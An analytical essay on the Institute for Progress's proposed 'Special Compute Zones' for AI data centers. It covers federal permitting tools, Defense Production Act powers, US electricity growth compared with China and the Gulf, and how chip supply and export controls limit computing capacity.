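IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power for clusters of at least 5 GW. In return, AI companies would have to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. IFP envisions zones with a combined capacity of tens to hundreds of gigawatts.

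The argument for the bargain is that AI companies have reason to spend less on security than the public would want. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind a rival that spends the money on a better model. If hackers steal the model, the company bears only part of the harm, because the thieves can run it cheaply and use it against other people. Most companies also lack the expertise to stop the most capable attackers. Faster access to power would give them a commercial reason to accept stricter rules.

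Companies in the zones would have to secure their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks. IFP lists several existing standards they should meet, including the highest level of the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. It also lists federal guidelines for "zero trust" systems, which give each user access only to what the current task requires.

IFP acknowledges that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants intelligence agencies to advise companies on threats, test data centers by trying to break in, screen staff with access to sensitive equipment, and help track hardware shipments.

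Federal support has carried such conditions before. Chipmakers that receive money under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories, must agree not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in China. The government can reclaim the money if they break the rules.

The bargain is weak because it binds only companies that need federal help. A company with private land, its own turbines and plenty of cash could refuse the terms and save the cost of the extra security. Its rivals in the zones would then face the competitive pressure that IFP wants to remove. The terms would work better if nearly every leading developer needed a zone, or if the law required the same security everywhere.

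### The legal tools

IFP wants an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies that control land, loans and security. A president can appoint one without a new law, but the czar could not take over decisions that Congress has assigned to particular agencies.

Federal agencies can already lease land for development. Building on federal land avoids many state and local permits but automatically triggers NEPA, as Fist explains in ChinaTalk's *Energy*. IFP therefore favors land that earlier projects have disturbed, where existing categorical exclusions cover some solar, storage and power line projects. Since 2023, agencies have also been able to adopt one another's exclusions.

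IFP called for a review of suitable federal sites, and RAND later did a similar comparison of 22 sites, 17 of which belong to DOE. RAND considered their energy supply, the surrounding energy system, other infrastructure, the environment, and governance and community factors. Stargate and Pantex, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri ranked highest. Stargate is a private data center project, while the other two are part of the US nuclear weapons complex. DOE had already selected four other sites for data centers in July 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

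A company seeking a DOE loan for a small reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design, site studies and licensing before receiving any of the loan. Some of those costs qualify for the loan, but DOE cannot pay them until the NEPA review is complete. IFP wants DOE to use categorical exclusions for activities with little or no physical effect, such as design work and buying materials, and to release the loan in stages.

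This is one of IFP's best-supported proposals. The Agriculture and Interior departments already have exclusions for routine financial transactions, and the reactor would still need a full review. But the proposal would leave taxpayers with part of the loss if the project failed, and an agency that had paid for a reactor's components might find it harder to reject the project.

**Priority orders.** Under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), the president can require suppliers to fill national defense orders before others. The Defense Department uses this power routinely. IFP would apply it to turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centers, and to parts and materials such as the steel in transformer cores. The law's definition of national defense includes energy production, but the government would still have to justify putting a private data center ahead of, say, a utility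 that serves homes and hospitals.

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president lend money to expand production that national defense requires, and this power is settled. IFP makes the more ambitious claim that a clause allowing the use of Title III "without regard to the limitations of existing law" could let agencies shorten or waive NEPA review, and perhaps override state environmental rules and local zoning.

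That reading is untested. IFP notes that DPA projects have always gone through NEPA review, which federal regulations require. It says courts have read similar clauses in other laws broadly, but the source it cites for the override is a paper by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, that advocates this use of the DPA. A court could reasonably decide that the clause removes limits on how the government lends and buys but does not override environmental law.

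**Emergency and national security exceptions.** IFP suggests four:

- NEPA rules allowed agencies to make alternative arrangements in an emergency, as the Defense Department did during the Gulf War. A race to build data centers, which companies plan years in advance, is a much less obvious emergency.
- Agencies can keep classified parts of a NEPA review secret. This is settled law, but a commercial data center would rarely be classified as a whole.
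- The Endangered Species Act requires an exemption if the defense secretary finds that national security makes it necessary. The text is clear, but it applies only to that law.
- IFP cites *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision, as a sign that courts may limit the remedies for NEPA violations when national security is at stake. The case was about whether the Navy had to publish a study concerning the storage of nuclear weapons, whose location was secret. It offers little support for a publicly announced data center.

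### The case against bypassing review

NEPA gives people near a project a chance to learn about its effects and object before the government commits itself. Local permits give communities a more direct say. Residents may have good reasons to object, including noise, pollution from backup generators and higher electricity bills. The Belfer Center's *Data Centers and Large-Scale Electric Growth*, which compares Virginia and Texas, finds a growing conflict over who should pay for grid expansion, as the usual practice of spreading costs across all customers breaks down.

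IFP argues that NEPA is a procedural law, which requires agencies to study environmental damage but does not stop them from allowing it. A project with a categorical exclusion would still have to comply with laws such as the Clean Water Act, and a reactor would still need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. IFP also notes that more than 99.5% of federal highway projects used exclusions in fiscal year 2022.

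This is a good defense of categorical exclusions, but it does not cover the rest of the plan. The endangered species exemption would set aside a substantive environmental law, and so might the proposed override of state rules. IFP also presents secrecy as an advantage because it would make projects harder to challenge in court, which is difficult to reconcile with its assurance that oversight would continue.

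The untested tools could also work against IFP's goal of reducing the uncertainty that makes investors demand higher returns. A project that skipped NEPA review based on a new reading of the DPA would probably face a lawsuit, and a lender would have to consider the chance that a court would stop construction halfway through.

### Federal action since January 2025

President Biden's executive order of January 2025 made federal land available for AI data centers. IFP objected that the order lacked a full plan for faster permits and did nothing about scarce equipment. It also objected to the requirement for new clean power. Gas with carbon capture qualified, but Fist thought that technology would take too long to deploy. IFP also considered the order's security requirements too weak.

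President Trump replaced the order on July 23, 2025, with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order drops the clean power requirement and supports gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants. It tells agencies to identify or create categorical exclusions for data centers. It also presumes that federal financial support covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA, a broader change than IFP's exclusion for early spending. The order offers much of the government's side of IFP's bargain, but it does not give data centers priority for turbines or make its benefits conditional on stronger security.

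The similarities do not show that IFP influenced the order, because others wanted similar measures. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed leasing federal land to avoid local zoning and conducting a single "programmatic" NEPA review for data centers. There is also no evidence that RAND's options paper shaped the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on the same day as the order. The government had received more than 10,000 comments on the plan. An article in C3 News Magazine has adopted IFP's term, calling for Special Compute Zones on DOE land with six-month permit deadlines and a presumption of approval.

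Four executive orders issued in May 2025 dealt with nuclear power. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another directed DOE to designate AI data centers at its sites as critical defense facilities where appropriate, which could strengthen a claim that the data centers serve national defense.

IFP relied on exceptions for emergencies and classified projects in the NEPA regulations. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that issued those regulations, withdrew all of them in April 2025. They were already in doubt when IFP published its plan, because a federal appeals court panel had written in November 2024 that the council had no power to issue binding rules. NEPA itself remains in force, and each agency now follows its own procedures, so these exceptions depend on what the agency in charge allows.

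The Supreme Court also made NEPA reviews harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, it upheld the review of a planned crude oil railway in Utah. The court ruled that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, and that judges should give agencies substantial deference. A developer that completes a NEPA review is now less likely to lose in court, which weakens the case for using the DPA to avoid the review.

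The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has taken up the larger problem of grid connections. In October 2025, the energy secretary directed it to consider federal rules for connecting customers that use more than 20 MW, which utilities and states had mostly handled. FERC has since issued a decision on data center connections, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. It also approved a "non-firm" transmission service for large customers in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid region in the central United States. These customers may be able to connect sooner because the grid operator can cut their supply when the system is short of capacity.

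The government was still using the DPA in late 2026, but for other energy projects. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reported that the administration also planned to use DPA funds to increase fuel refining. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime mobilization law into a general way to subsidize favored industries. IFP's plan would extend the law further, though it would require companies to provide a security benefit in return.

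## How the United States compares with China and other hosts

Forecasts of an American power shortage have raised two worries, either of which could come true without the other. One is that China can build power plants faster and so overtake the United States in AI. The other is that American companies will move their data centers to countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

In its published findings, as quoted by TweakTown, RAND warns that companies may have to build AI infrastructure abroad, which could weaken the American advantage in computing and make theft of intellectual property more likely. RAND researchers discussed China's power supply in a separate working paper three months later. IFP makes arguments about both relocation and China, but its evidence on how fast China builds is much stronger than its evidence that American companies are leaving.

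### China's electricity supply

IFP's figures for annual growth in generation, 50 GW in China and 5 GW in the United States, make sense only as average output, though IFP does not say whether they are for average output or capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. If American generation stayed near its 2023 level throughout, China's average output grew by about 44 GW a year. Adding 50 GW of capacity a year could not have produced that much growth, because most plants run well below capacity.

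The 5 GW figure is almost certainly average output too. According to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, American capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and about 2024, or 12 GW a year. Much of the new capacity was solar and wind, which replaced coal plants that could run at any time. CSIS estimates that the capacity available at peak demand did not grow.

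*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), cites IFP's 50 GW figure for China as "new capacity" and gives just 1 GW a year for the United States. The American figure is far too low for capacity but plausible for growth in average output, since US electricity use has barely grown since 2007. The paper's comparison is fairer than IFP's in one respect, because both numbers describe the past, whereas IFP compares China's record with an American forecast. But the United States needed little more electricity, so its slow growth is weak evidence of how fast it could build.

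The table converts Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures for 2023 into average output.

| Place | Electricity generated in 2023 | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9,500 TWh | 1,084 GW |
| United States | 4,300 TWh | 491 GW |
| India | 1,900 TWh | 217 GW |
| Gulf countries | 800 TWh | 91 GW |

At 50 GW a year, China would take less than three years to add the 130 GW that IFP forecast for new AI demand worldwide. Columbia Business School estimates that China's data centers used 100 TWh in 2024, or about 1.1% of national demand, compared with 180 TWh and just over 4% in the United States. China could double its data centers' electricity use with about three months' growth in generation.

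The Institute for Progress (IFP) uses China's nuclear program to show what fast construction can achieve. China built 25 GW of nuclear capacity between 2014 and 2019, enough for five of the largest AI clusters IFP considers, but only about a tenth of the capacity China added from all sources in that period. According to IFP, nearly every Chinese nuclear plant that has started up since 2010 took less than seven years to build.

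China also builds power lines quickly. Kalra and colleagues describe a 7.2 GW line that runs 1,287 miles from dams in Sichuan to the east coast and took less than three years to build. In the United States, the 732-mile TransWest Express, planned to carry 3 GW from Wyoming to the Southwest, took more than 15 years to go from proposal to groundbreaking. The two periods are not equivalent because one covers construction and the other planning, but the planning delay is the problem that IFP wants to solve.

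The Institute for Progress counts China's dependence on coal, which provides 61% of its electricity, as an American advantage because gas emits half as much carbon. For running data centers, though, coal is more of an advantage for China, since coal plants provide firm power. Kalra and colleagues note that China's power supply has been less reliable than that of the United States, and that China wastes some of its solar and wind power because transmission has not kept up.

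Under its East Data West Computing program, launched in 2022, China is building eight groups of data centers and shifting work from the crowded east coast to western provinces with more land and power. The government had invested $6.1 billion directly by mid-2024 and attracted another $28 billion. IFP also reports that the state-owned Bank of China has committed $140 billion to AI data centers for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. By comparison, the biggest American technology companies expected to spend about $670 billion in 2026 alone, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

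Kalra and colleagues argue that such market comparisons can underestimate China, because its government can pay for projects that private investors would reject. The government began a 50-year plan to move water from south to north, at an estimated cost of $62 billion, without evidence that the northern cities could pay for the water. The researchers also warn that officials in China and the Gulf have reason to exaggerate their progress. They cite the planned Saudi city of Neom, which has had to shrink even as its cost rose to $1 trillion.

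### American data centers abroad

Most of IFP's evidence for relocation consists of plans and investments:

- Scala, an American-owned data center company, proposed a 5 GW campus in Brazil in 2024 for work that could not find power in the United States.
- Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the UAE, and planned a geothermal data center with it in Kenya, starting at 100 MW.
- BlackRock and an Emirati state fund were raising money for AI data centers and their power supply.

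None of these examples shows a company giving up an American site. Scala was still looking for customers, and the BlackRock fund was to invest around the world. Companies also build abroad to be near their users or to comply with laws on where data must stay.

The strongest example is a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 broke ground on the first gigawatt in 2025. G42 will operate the campus with American companies, and Epoch AI lists the full campus as planned for 2030. It would be as large as IFP's biggest cluster and more than twice the size of any American site that Epoch AI expects by mid-2028.

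IFP attributes the Gulf's appeal to cheap fossil fuels and state funds that can pay construction costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed matters more. They modeled the lifetime value of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries, not including China, and estimated how long a typical project takes from approval to first operation. The UAE was fastest at 22 months, followed by the United States at 24, while Germany took 42. A one-year delay would cost an American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, compared with $441 million if its electricity price doubled.

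The UAE's overall advantage was only 3.5%. A one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. These results support the think tanks' view that slow power connections can drive companies away, but also suggest that in 2026 the United States was still one of the fastest places to build. Its speed depends partly on data centers that generate their own power and on a few welcoming states such as Texas.

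War has since made the Gulf riskier. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month construction delay and higher building and insurance costs would put the UAE 1.7% behind the United States. A prolonged war would put it 7.8% behind, in sixth place.

The Gulf's power system is also too small to support most of the world's new AI computing. The 130 GW that IFP forecasts exceeds the average output of all the region's power plants. One 5 GW campus running continuously would use about 5% of the region's 2023 generation. But the Gulf could host several of the largest training clusters, which IFP most wants to keep in the United States.

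### Reasons to train models at home

The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects companies to run inference near their users but says they can train models wherever they find enough land, power and chips. American developers have produced about 70% of the models that set a new record for training computation since 2020. IFP gives three reasons to keep model training in the United States: American companies would capture more of the economic value, the government could oversee the most powerful models, and American intelligence agencies could help protect those models from theft.

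It suggests that the government might reserve new power for training, but that this would probably not be enough. If companies split their computing evenly between training and inference, training alone would need more than twice the power that IFP expected the United States to add.

The economic argument depends on who owns a data center as well as where it is. An American company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi can still sell it worldwide, but the United States would lose construction work, jobs and some tax revenue, and the host would gain bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a host government can tax and inspect a data center but does not automatically control the models inside it.

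Oversight and security are better reasons to host AI computing in the United States. American officials can enter a data center in Texas much more easily than one in the Gulf, where several governments have close ties to China. But locating data centers in the United States is not enough to prevent theft. The Institute for Progress cites a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and a former Google engineer charged with stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies.

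Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend spreading data center construction across democratic countries, since the United States may not be able to build enough by itself. Together with its main allies and India, the United States generates far more electricity than China. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank focused on national security, also supports exporting chips to allies, partly because American companies need data centers there. Both proposals would reduce the pressure on the US grid but leave some American computing under foreign laws.

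### Why spare electricity is not enough

A country needs both chips and electricity, and whichever is scarcer limits how much computing it can do:

Usable computing = the smaller of what the available chips can do and what the available power can run.

In an example with invented numbers, each chip needs 1 kilowatt, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Country A's chips each do one unit of computing, while Country B's less efficient chips each do half a unit.

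| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Power available for AI | 10 GW | 40 GW |
| Chips | 12 million | 6 million |
| Computing the chips can do | 12 million units | 3 million units |
| Computing the power can run | 10 million units | 20 million units |
| Usable computing | 10 million units | 3 million units |

Country B has four times as much power as Country A but less than a third as much usable computing. Its 6 million chips use only 6 GW, so another power plant would not help. To match Country A, it would need either 20 million of its own chips in total or 7 million of Country A's chips in addition to the 6 million it has. It has enough electricity for either. With 40 million of its own chips, it would have twice as much usable computing as Country A.

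Country A is short of power, so 2 million of its chips are idle. It could sell them to Country B without losing any computing, and Country B's computing would rise from 3 million units to 5 million. If Country A had only 9 million chips, it would have power to spare, and every chip it sold would reduce its own computing. Whether exporting chips reduces a country's computing therefore depends on whether it is short of chips or power.

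The main American shortage appears to have shifted from electricity to chips. In March 2025, CSIS reported that large technology companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned. CNAS concluded in May 2026 that power had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chips had become the tighter one. TSMC said in late 2025 that demand for its most advanced production was about three times what it could supply. Memory was also scarce, and renting an H100 cost more than it had several years earlier.

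CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power the significant constraint on AI progress and argues that the advantage will go to countries that get the most AI output from each unit of electricity. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI said a few months later that its constraint had shifted to chips.

CNAS's conclusion takes into account data centers that American companies build abroad. CNAS warns that without them, the supply of sites with power could again become a tighter limit than the supply of chips. The same could happen when chip production catches up with demand, which TSMC does not expect before 2027. A chip shortage in 2026 does not contradict the forecasts of a power shortage in 2030, since a gas turbine ordered in 2026 may not arrive until the next decade.

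China is still short of chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make. The Gulf also depends on imported chips, which the United States can withhold.

### The American lead in computing

Pilz and Heim, who co-wrote RAND's main report, also co-wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which collects data on about 500 large AI systems. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, and adding a single large system could change the shares noticeably. China's apparent peak of 40% in early 2022 may result from missing data.

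The five-to-one ratio is for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Many newer chips can also work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. Counting each system at the fastest precision it supports, the paper puts the United States at the equivalent of 850,000 H100s and China at 110,000, a ratio of nearly eight to one.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead to US companies' early dominance of cloud computing and AI development. They expect power to become the main constraint on the largest systems, but still expect the United States to stay ahead for at least six more years, until about 2031. A power shortage can slow American growth without giving anyone else the chips to catch up. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the United States and its allies control much of the equipment needed to make them. Washington could also withhold chips from a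 foreign project that threatened the American lead.

The prediction therefore depends on export controls continuing to work. It is less reassuring about relocation, since the United States could stay well ahead of China and still lose several of its largest training clusters to the Gulf.

### Chinese chips and US export controls

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's own chip production was 1% to 4% of the American level in 2025 and would be 1% to 2% in 2026. Export controls have kept China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, and Chinese companies have struggled to develop their own.

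Imports could increase China's supply of AI chips much faster than domestic production. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began to consider licenses to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's leading chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year.

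China would have little trouble powering them, since it adds the 1.3 GW that a million such chips need in around ten days.

If Chinese production is 1% to 2% of the American level and imports add four times that amount, the two estimates together imply that China's new supply in 2026 would rise to roughly 5% to 10% of American production. That would help Chinese developers a great deal but still leave them far behind.

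The rule limits sales to half the number of the same chips shipped to American customers, and exporters must certify that the sales will not reduce supply in the United States. IFP finds little public evidence that selling existing stock would reduce that supply. Combined sales of H100s and H200s, excluding China, fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to newer models.

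Making new H200s for China would use some of the same memory and factory capacity that newer chips need. IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s. The United States would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This estimate assumes that suppliers cannot make more of the shared memory and that American companies have the electricity to run the B200s. If electricity were the tighter limit, the US loss would be smaller.

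Events in March 2026 support IFP's argument. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s for China when it stopped production, reportedly because Beijing had not approved the imports. It used the capacity for its next generation of chips, which American companies had ordered. Later that month, its chief executive said Beijing had approved them and production would resume. China's access to American chips therefore depends on its own government as well as Washington.

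Supporters of limited sales argue that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and slow the development of Chinese alternatives. CNAS replies that Beijing is already spending billions on its own chip industry and will continue whether or not it can buy H200s. CNAS also wants stronger measures against smuggling, including devices that verify where exported chips are.

China's advantage in electricity will matter more as its chip supply grows. If Chinese chip production started at 1% to 2% of the American level in 2026 and doubled every year relative to it, China would catch up in about six or seven years. With imports, China's supply could start at 5% to 10% of the American level and, at the same rate, catch up in three or four years, around 2030. But imports would make up four-fifths of that starting supply, so catching up by then would require the United States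 to keep raising its limits on chip exports to China, or Chinese factories to replace the imports.
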